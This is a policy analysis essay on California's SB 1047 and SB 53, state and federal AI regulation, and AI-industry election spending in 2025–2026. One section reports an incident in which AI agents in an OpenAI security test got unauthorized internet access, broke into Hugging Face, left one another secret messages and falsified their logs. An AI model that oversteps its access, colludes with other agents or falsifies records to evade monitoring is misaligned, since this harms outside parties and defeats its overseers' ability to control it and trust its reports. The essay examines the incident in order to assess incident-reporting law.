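SB 53 provides the clearest evidence of borrowing. The Assembly committee wrote that SB 53 drew on SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the working group's report. The New York draft then copied SB 53 almost word for word. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 inspired the frameworks in both New York and Illinois. Cuéllar co-wrote the paper, so he was helping to assess the influence of his own group's ideas, but the New York draft supports the claim for that state.

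Direct influence from SB 1047 is harder to establish. The original RAISE bill counted a model acting without a user's request, or the theft or escape of a model, as an incident if the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. That definition is so close to SB 1047's that copying seems likely. The annual audits in Illinois also resemble SB 1047's, but by then the working group and an earlier draft of SB 53 had also proposed outside checks. SB 813 has less in common with SB 1047, since it sets up a market for verification that developers don't have to use.

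Wiener's fight shaped other states' laws, mostly through the compromise he accepted after losing. In New York, companies cited that compromise to argue for weakening a stronger bill.

### The OpenAI incident under the two texts

In June and July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test gained unauthorized access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research nonprofit METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that some had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have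 covered it.

SB 53 and SB 1047 would probably both have applied to the models. They share the same computing threshold, and a leading OpenAI model of 2026 would very likely have passed it, along with SB 1047's cost threshold. Snow's objection concerned the seriousness of the incident, not the size of the model. OpenAI's internal testing would not have excluded the models from SB 53, since the law's reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use.

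SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways. Three of them don't fit:

- Unauthorized access to a model's parameters, or their theft, counts only if it results in death or injury.
- Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody is known to have been hurt.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if the risk has materialized. The law defines such a risk by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but this one was nowhere near that scale.

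The remaining definition comes much closer to fitting the incident. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is injured, and falsified logs look like this kind of deception. The definition excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but the test was meant to measure hacking skill, which isn't obviously the same as testing whether agents will deceive their developer. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Snow's conclusion is defensible if the break-in did not meet that standard, but the wording did not require it.

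SB 1047's definition was broader. It included a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, and a critical failure of the controls on a model. The breakout fits both descriptions well, and neither required an injury. But Wiener's claim also depends on whether the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, as the bill required. Agents that would attack an outside company and hide it could plausibly cause worse harm next time. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the break-in revealed a danger without increasing it, and that Hugging Face's losses were far below $500 million. Wiener is probably right that SB 1047 would have required a report, but this was less certain than he suggested.

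The reporting deadlines differ more clearly. SB 1047 allowed 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. If OpenAI had recognized a reportable incident on July 13, the last day the outside investigators examined, its report would have been due on July 16 under SB 1047 and July 28 under SB 53. But according to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May. The due date therefore depends on when OpenAI knew enough for the reporting period to begin, and the investigators had agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

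SB 1047 would have legally required an auditor to check compliance, whatever OpenAI preferred. But the annual audits were to begin in 2026, and the first could have come after July. The audits dropped from SB 53 would not have started until 2030, so restoring them would have made no difference in this case.

### Reporting it and preventing it

Nathan Calvin, whose organization Encode co-sponsored both of Wiener's bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have started work on mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent such incidents. The claim about prevention is uncertain because the agents escaped during an evaluation. The bill required developers to test for dangerous capabilities, and add safeguards based on the results, only before using a model for anything beyond training and reasonable evaluation. OpenAI would already have needed a safety protocol and cybersecurity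 protections, but the bill's cybersecurity requirements mainly addressed theft and misuse. The required shutdown capability could have ended the attack only after somebody noticed it.

Early reporting might have helped more. Mission Local recounted a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a separate incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. If OpenAI had reported that incident within 72 hours, the attorney general would have had weeks to ask questions or go to court before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI would have had to recognize the incident, and the state would have had to act quickly on an unfamiliar kind of report. SB 1047 would have improved the chances of a warning, but there is little basis for saying it would have stopped the attack.

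Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, and California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. These actions support Kohler and Klaus's 2024 view that existing law already covered some of what SB 1047 addressed, though a lawsuit four months later cannot replace a report within days.

### Judging the veto again

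A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have advanced state AI policy by, "very roughly", two years. Mission Local did not name the employee or explain the calculation. The estimate is consistent with the dates, since Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and returned to several of its ideas in September 2026. It depends on the law surviving its first two years without major amendments or a successful court challenge. California still has no law requiring audits, so the delay for those is already longer than two years.

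Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York assembly, called the veto a mistake and said that national security policy should not wait for an attack. Newsom's spokeswoman, Tara Gallegos, replied that critics were ignoring SB 53, which was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Office of Emergency Services added that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. These are fair descriptions of SB 53, but they don't explain why its definition didn't cover an event so close to what the working group had warned about.

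Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren told Mission Local that they did not regret signing the 2024 congressional letter against SB 1047. Khanna said federal regulation was better, and proposed an AI Safety Institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blamed for the incident. But Congress had not yet passed a comprehensive AI law, which left the problem with the states for the time being.

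OpenAI changed its position first, asking California on August 21 to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. This would have covered the attack on Hugging Face but might not cover a breakout that stayed within OpenAI's own systems.

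On September 18, Newsom went further and ordered proposals for outside evaluators, a kill switch and reporting of "a range of loss-of-control incidents", Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. At an October hearing on SB 53, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a comprehensive package of bills, Leathley (2026) wrote in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. She had said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the existing law.

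Newsom's office published the resulting recommendations on November 18 in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have the state set baseline standards. In some respects they go beyond SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut down their models but did not let officials order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors.

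None of this was law by early December. In *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, Wolffe (2026) reported that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that Newsom planned an executive order so agencies could start preparing. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January and has promised independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

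## Political spending and the federal debate, 2025–2026

In August 2025, a month before Newsom signed SB 53, a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and nonprofits with more than $100 million to spend on elections. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The network's backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz and Conway had both worked against SB 1047. The fight over Wiener's bill may have led the AI industry to start spending on elections, though the overlap alone does not show this.

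### Where the idea came from

The method came from the cryptocurrency industry. Its super PAC network, Fairshake, spent about $135 million in 2024, often on ads that attacked a candidate without mentioning crypto. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, lists spending of $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against the California Senate candidate Katie Porter and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York. All three lost, and the next Congress began passing laws the industry wanted.

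Some of the people involved also came from crypto. Andreessen Horowitz had funded Fairshake, and Josh Vlasto, a founder of Leading the Future, had been Fairshake's spokesman. Chris Lehane, who had run much of the political work at the crypto exchange Coinbase, was by then OpenAI's head of global affairs. Transformer quoted a Wall Street Journal report that he took part in early conversations about the need for industry-friendly AI policy.

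SB 1047 was also an odd example of why the industry needed to spend on elections, because it had beaten the bill by lobbying. The industry's big defeat came in Washington on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill the House had passed. Leading the Future launched eight weeks later. The timing suggests that the vote added urgency, but Lehane's conversations took place "earlier in the year" and may have started before the vote.

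SB 1047 probably still mattered as a warning that one state could write rules for the whole industry. Leading the Future planned to start its state work in California and New York, and its most expensive target was Alex Bores, whose RAISE bill in New York resembled SB 1047. The bill therefore helps explain the network's choice of targets more than its existence.

Meta's spending fits the SB 1047 explanation better. The same month, the company announced its own committee for California state races, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and planned to put tens of millions of dollars into it. Meta had opposed SB 1047, and the next such bill would come before the same legislature. Tallies of congressional spending don't include this committee.

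The opposing network, Public First, started a few months after Leading the Future and supports stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions to the associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that none of it pay for election work. This condition restricts less than it seems to, because a group that can cover its other costs with Anthropic's money can spend more of its remaining donations on campaigns.

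### What the money bought

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife were also among its largest donors. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, reports that the network moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations and that a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

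The largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Bores was running. Stan reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's combined total for the two networks was slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but it isn't clear that it achieved anything else. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not reject the policy. Bores's side spent nearly twice as much and still lost, which makes it harder to argue that money decided the race. The day before the primary, Piper called the network's strategy a failure, arguing that Fairshake had succeeded because few voters followed crypto, whereas Americans were starting to care a great deal about AI. Bores's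 defeat doesn't refute her argument about voter attention, but she judged the strategy before the result was known. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". A losing candidate in his position would want to believe that, but it may also be true.

After the primaries, the AI networks mostly avoided close races. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but contested general election races accounted for only 5% of their direct spending by late October, Sledge found. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centers and feared for their jobs. Leading the Future still had money to spend, reporting $34 million in cash before the election. It may have been avoiding a backlash, as Claypool thinks, or preferred to buy goodwill cheaply from candidates sure to win.

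Leading the Future's preferred candidate lost in the competitive race where it spent the most. Two super PACs linked to the group backed Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews. Andrews called her "Data Center Darline". Stan put the spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, put the industry's total for Graham at nearly $4.1 million. Most Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost.

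By White's count, crypto and AI groups backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, and they spent $74.7 million on those losing efforts. But more than $64 million of that was crypto money spent in Ohio against Sherrod Brown, who won back a Senate seat, so the AI groups' losses were much smaller than the overall count makes them look. White also counted Colorado as a success for Public First, which spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, who lost his seat to the Democrat Manny Rutinel.

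### Why results are weak evidence

A super PAC can produce a high win rate by choosing safe candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) sorts the races behind Fairshake's claimed success rate of about 92% by difficulty. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. The 74 wins are almost no evidence that its spending worked, since those candidates would very probably have won without help.

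Defeats can also be misleading evidence of the effect of political spending. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped shape important races. Voters also rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Republicans in close races were in trouble that year regardless of who paid for the ads. Public First's win in Colorado is likewise weaker evidence that its spending worked, because it backed the Democratic side.

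Fairshake spent $40 million against Brown in Ohio in 2024 and took credit when he lost. The crypto industry spent more than $64 million against him in 2026, and he won. The two results suggest that Fairshake took too much credit in 2024, though they do not prove that the money was useless, because the opponent and the national mood had changed. Leading the Future had copied Fairshake because of the 2024 results.

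Election results may also be the wrong measure. Much of Fairshake's influence came from politicians' fear of becoming its next target, and a network could get what it wanted from legislators who never faced an ad. Leading the Future lobbied on the RAISE Act before any of the 2026 votes, and New York's governor did weaken that bill. But fear does not seem to have lasted in Washington. Four days after the election, Wilkins (2026) reported in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* that incoming Democrats were already working on rules for the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

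### Wiener's race

Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat in November against Connie Chan, a city supervisor and fellow Democrat whom Pelosi had endorsed. Public First Action supported him with more than $3 million. Some accounts describe this as a contribution to his campaign, but federal law bars corporations, including nonprofit ones, from giving to candidates, so the group must have spent it independently. Zhou's October article, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (2026), described a reported "another $3 million", which suggests that the group had already spent money on him.

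*Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate* (Zhou, 2026) reported that Chan used the money to question Wiener's independence at a debate that month. Wiener replied that he had regulated AI. After the election, he said the group had backed him because no other American lawmaker had got AI regulation passed before him, according to *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarized an MIT Technology Review interview. That is too broad, since Colorado enacted an AI law in 2024, but he has a better claim to having passed the first state law on frontier AI safety.

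Wiener wrote SB 1047 before Public First existed, so its money can't have bought his interest in regulation. It is less clear whether he would now support a rule that Anthropic disliked. In December he asked Congress to limit the computing power that companies use to develop AI and to block AI systems from improving themselves, and both would constrain Anthropic. This is some evidence of independence, although it is easy to demand a rule that has no immediate prospect of passing.

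Wiener already had a $3 million fundraising lead of his own in mid-October, according to Gilman and Zhou (2026) in *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant*, so his victory doesn't show that $3 million of outside support decides a race. It also doesn't show that San Francisco voted for SB 1047. Both candidates wanted to restrain AI, as Pho (2026) reported in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI*, so voters had no opponent of regulation to reject. The race was close enough that the outside money could have mattered, but nobody has published before-and-after polling that would show whether it did.

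### The fight over state laws

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, remained an open question after the Senate's 99–1 vote. The ban that senators rejected would not have replaced state rules with federal ones, so they could still support preemption as part of a broader law. By November 2025, Republicans were circulating new language to block state AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

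When that effort stalled, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025. It told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed officials to look for ways to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration opposed. Wiener called the administration's approach "absurd" and "actually outrageous" in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. He also predicted that outside audits, which were dropped from SB 53, could return under California's next governor.

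An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. To override one, the agencies must persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC has contested each federal attempt since the order and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. California was still applying SB 53 in August 2026, when state officials explained why OpenAI's break-in did not require a report.

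Congress came closer to a bargain in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. SB 1047 would have required only one audit a year, and SB 53 requires none. On audits, the draft offered supporters of SB 1047 more than they had sought in California, but in exchange they would have had to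 give up new state laws for three years.

That month Trump also signed an order for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department then used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, concluded that the government was licensing models in practice. Under SB 1047, which its critics called heavy-handed, officials would have had to go to court to hold back a release.

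The argument for one national rule is stronger than one would guess from the Senate vote. A developer cannot sensibly train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state sets policy for people who have no vote there. Federal agencies also hold most of the expertise and classified information about weapons. Leading the Future wants a single rulebook that overrides state laws, but a supporter of strict regulation could want one too. The objection to a patchwork of state laws is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because New York and Illinois borrowed from SB 53 and their laws apply to a few companies that can easily afford lawyers. A company could meet both New York's and California's reporting deadlines by following the shorter one.

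Wiener still prefers a federal law, and told Mission Local (2026) that "in an ideal world" there would be federal AI standards. But he supports state action in the meantime. His campaign's *AI That Benefits Everyone* argues that the House ban would have stopped every level of government from acting while Congress did nothing. He also thinks states are useful places to test policy, and some recent evidence supports this. Illinois adopted the audits that California had dropped, and the OpenAI break-in showed that California's definition of an incident was too narrow.

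This argument weakens if Congress acts. Wiener opposes "broad" preemption and promises to defend the states when Washington won't govern. He hasn't made clear whether he would trade state laws for a strong federal one, and he may soon have to decide. No federal statute had displaced the state laws by early December 2026, and a Democratic majority is unlikely to pass a plain ban on state AI laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

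### What Wiener wants from Congress

At an event on December 3, Wiener said that the new Congress should take "very strong action" on AI within 100 days, according to *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026). In the spring, his platform mostly extended his California bills, but he has since added to his demands. The table compares his main demands with SB 1047.

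| Wiener's federal proposal | Was it in SB 1047? |
|---|---|
| Published safety plans and incident reports | Yes |
| Outside checks on developers | Yes, every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes |
| Kill switch | Yes, for copies under the developer's control |
| Public computing for researchers and startups | Yes, as CalCompute |
| Court orders to stop development after repeated, willful violations | Partly; the attorney general could ask a court to order a change in conduct |
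| A federal AI regulator | Partly; a state board, after amendments removed a new division |
| Minimum safety standards | Partly; developers wrote their own plans but had to take reasonable care |
| Publication of "model specs", which explain how a company has trained a model to behave | No |
| A block on recursive self-improvement | No |
| A cap on computing power for AI research, development and training | No; computing power only determined which models the bill covered |

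The main omission from Wiener's federal platform is liability for catastrophic harm, which he had described as the point of SB 1047. The platform relies instead on a regulator, minimum standards and fines. Officials would have to define in advance at least part of what reasonable care with a frontier model means, which would answer Dean Ball's complaint that nobody knew. The platform would also give government much more control over how companies build AI than SB 1047 would have.

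The last two proposals go furthest. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, and Wiener called it "the definition of loss of control". He wants to block it at least until strong safeguards exist, and perhaps permanently. His concern grew after the research group METR published a report that many read as evidence that Anthropic had reached recursive self-improvement. It would be hard to decide what to block, since AI already writes much of the code at the leading labs. The cap on computing raises a similar problem. Wiener would favor consumer products and safety research, but safety researchers often need to train and test capable models, and somebody would have to decide which experiments qualified.

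According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, Ro Khanna, who signed the 2024 congressional letter against SB 1047, planned a bill that would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. In September, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, had already found more lawmakers willing to regulate AI, though he warned that regulation might take time.

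Wiener's influence is harder to predict. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, noted that he joins a majority that seems ready to regulate AI, but as a freshman. In Sacramento he could write a bill and steer it through a 40-member Senate. He will now be one of 435 representatives in a House where seniority matters a great deal and party leaders decide which bills reach the floor. He wants a seat on a select committee on AI, but Democrats must first create the committee and then choose him.

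A bill that passed the House would normally still need 60 votes in the Senate and then Trump's signature. Trump has called concerns about catastrophic AI risk a "hoax". Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, which Democrats cannot reach without many Republican votes. Wiener told MIT Technology Review that he was only "cautiously optimistic".
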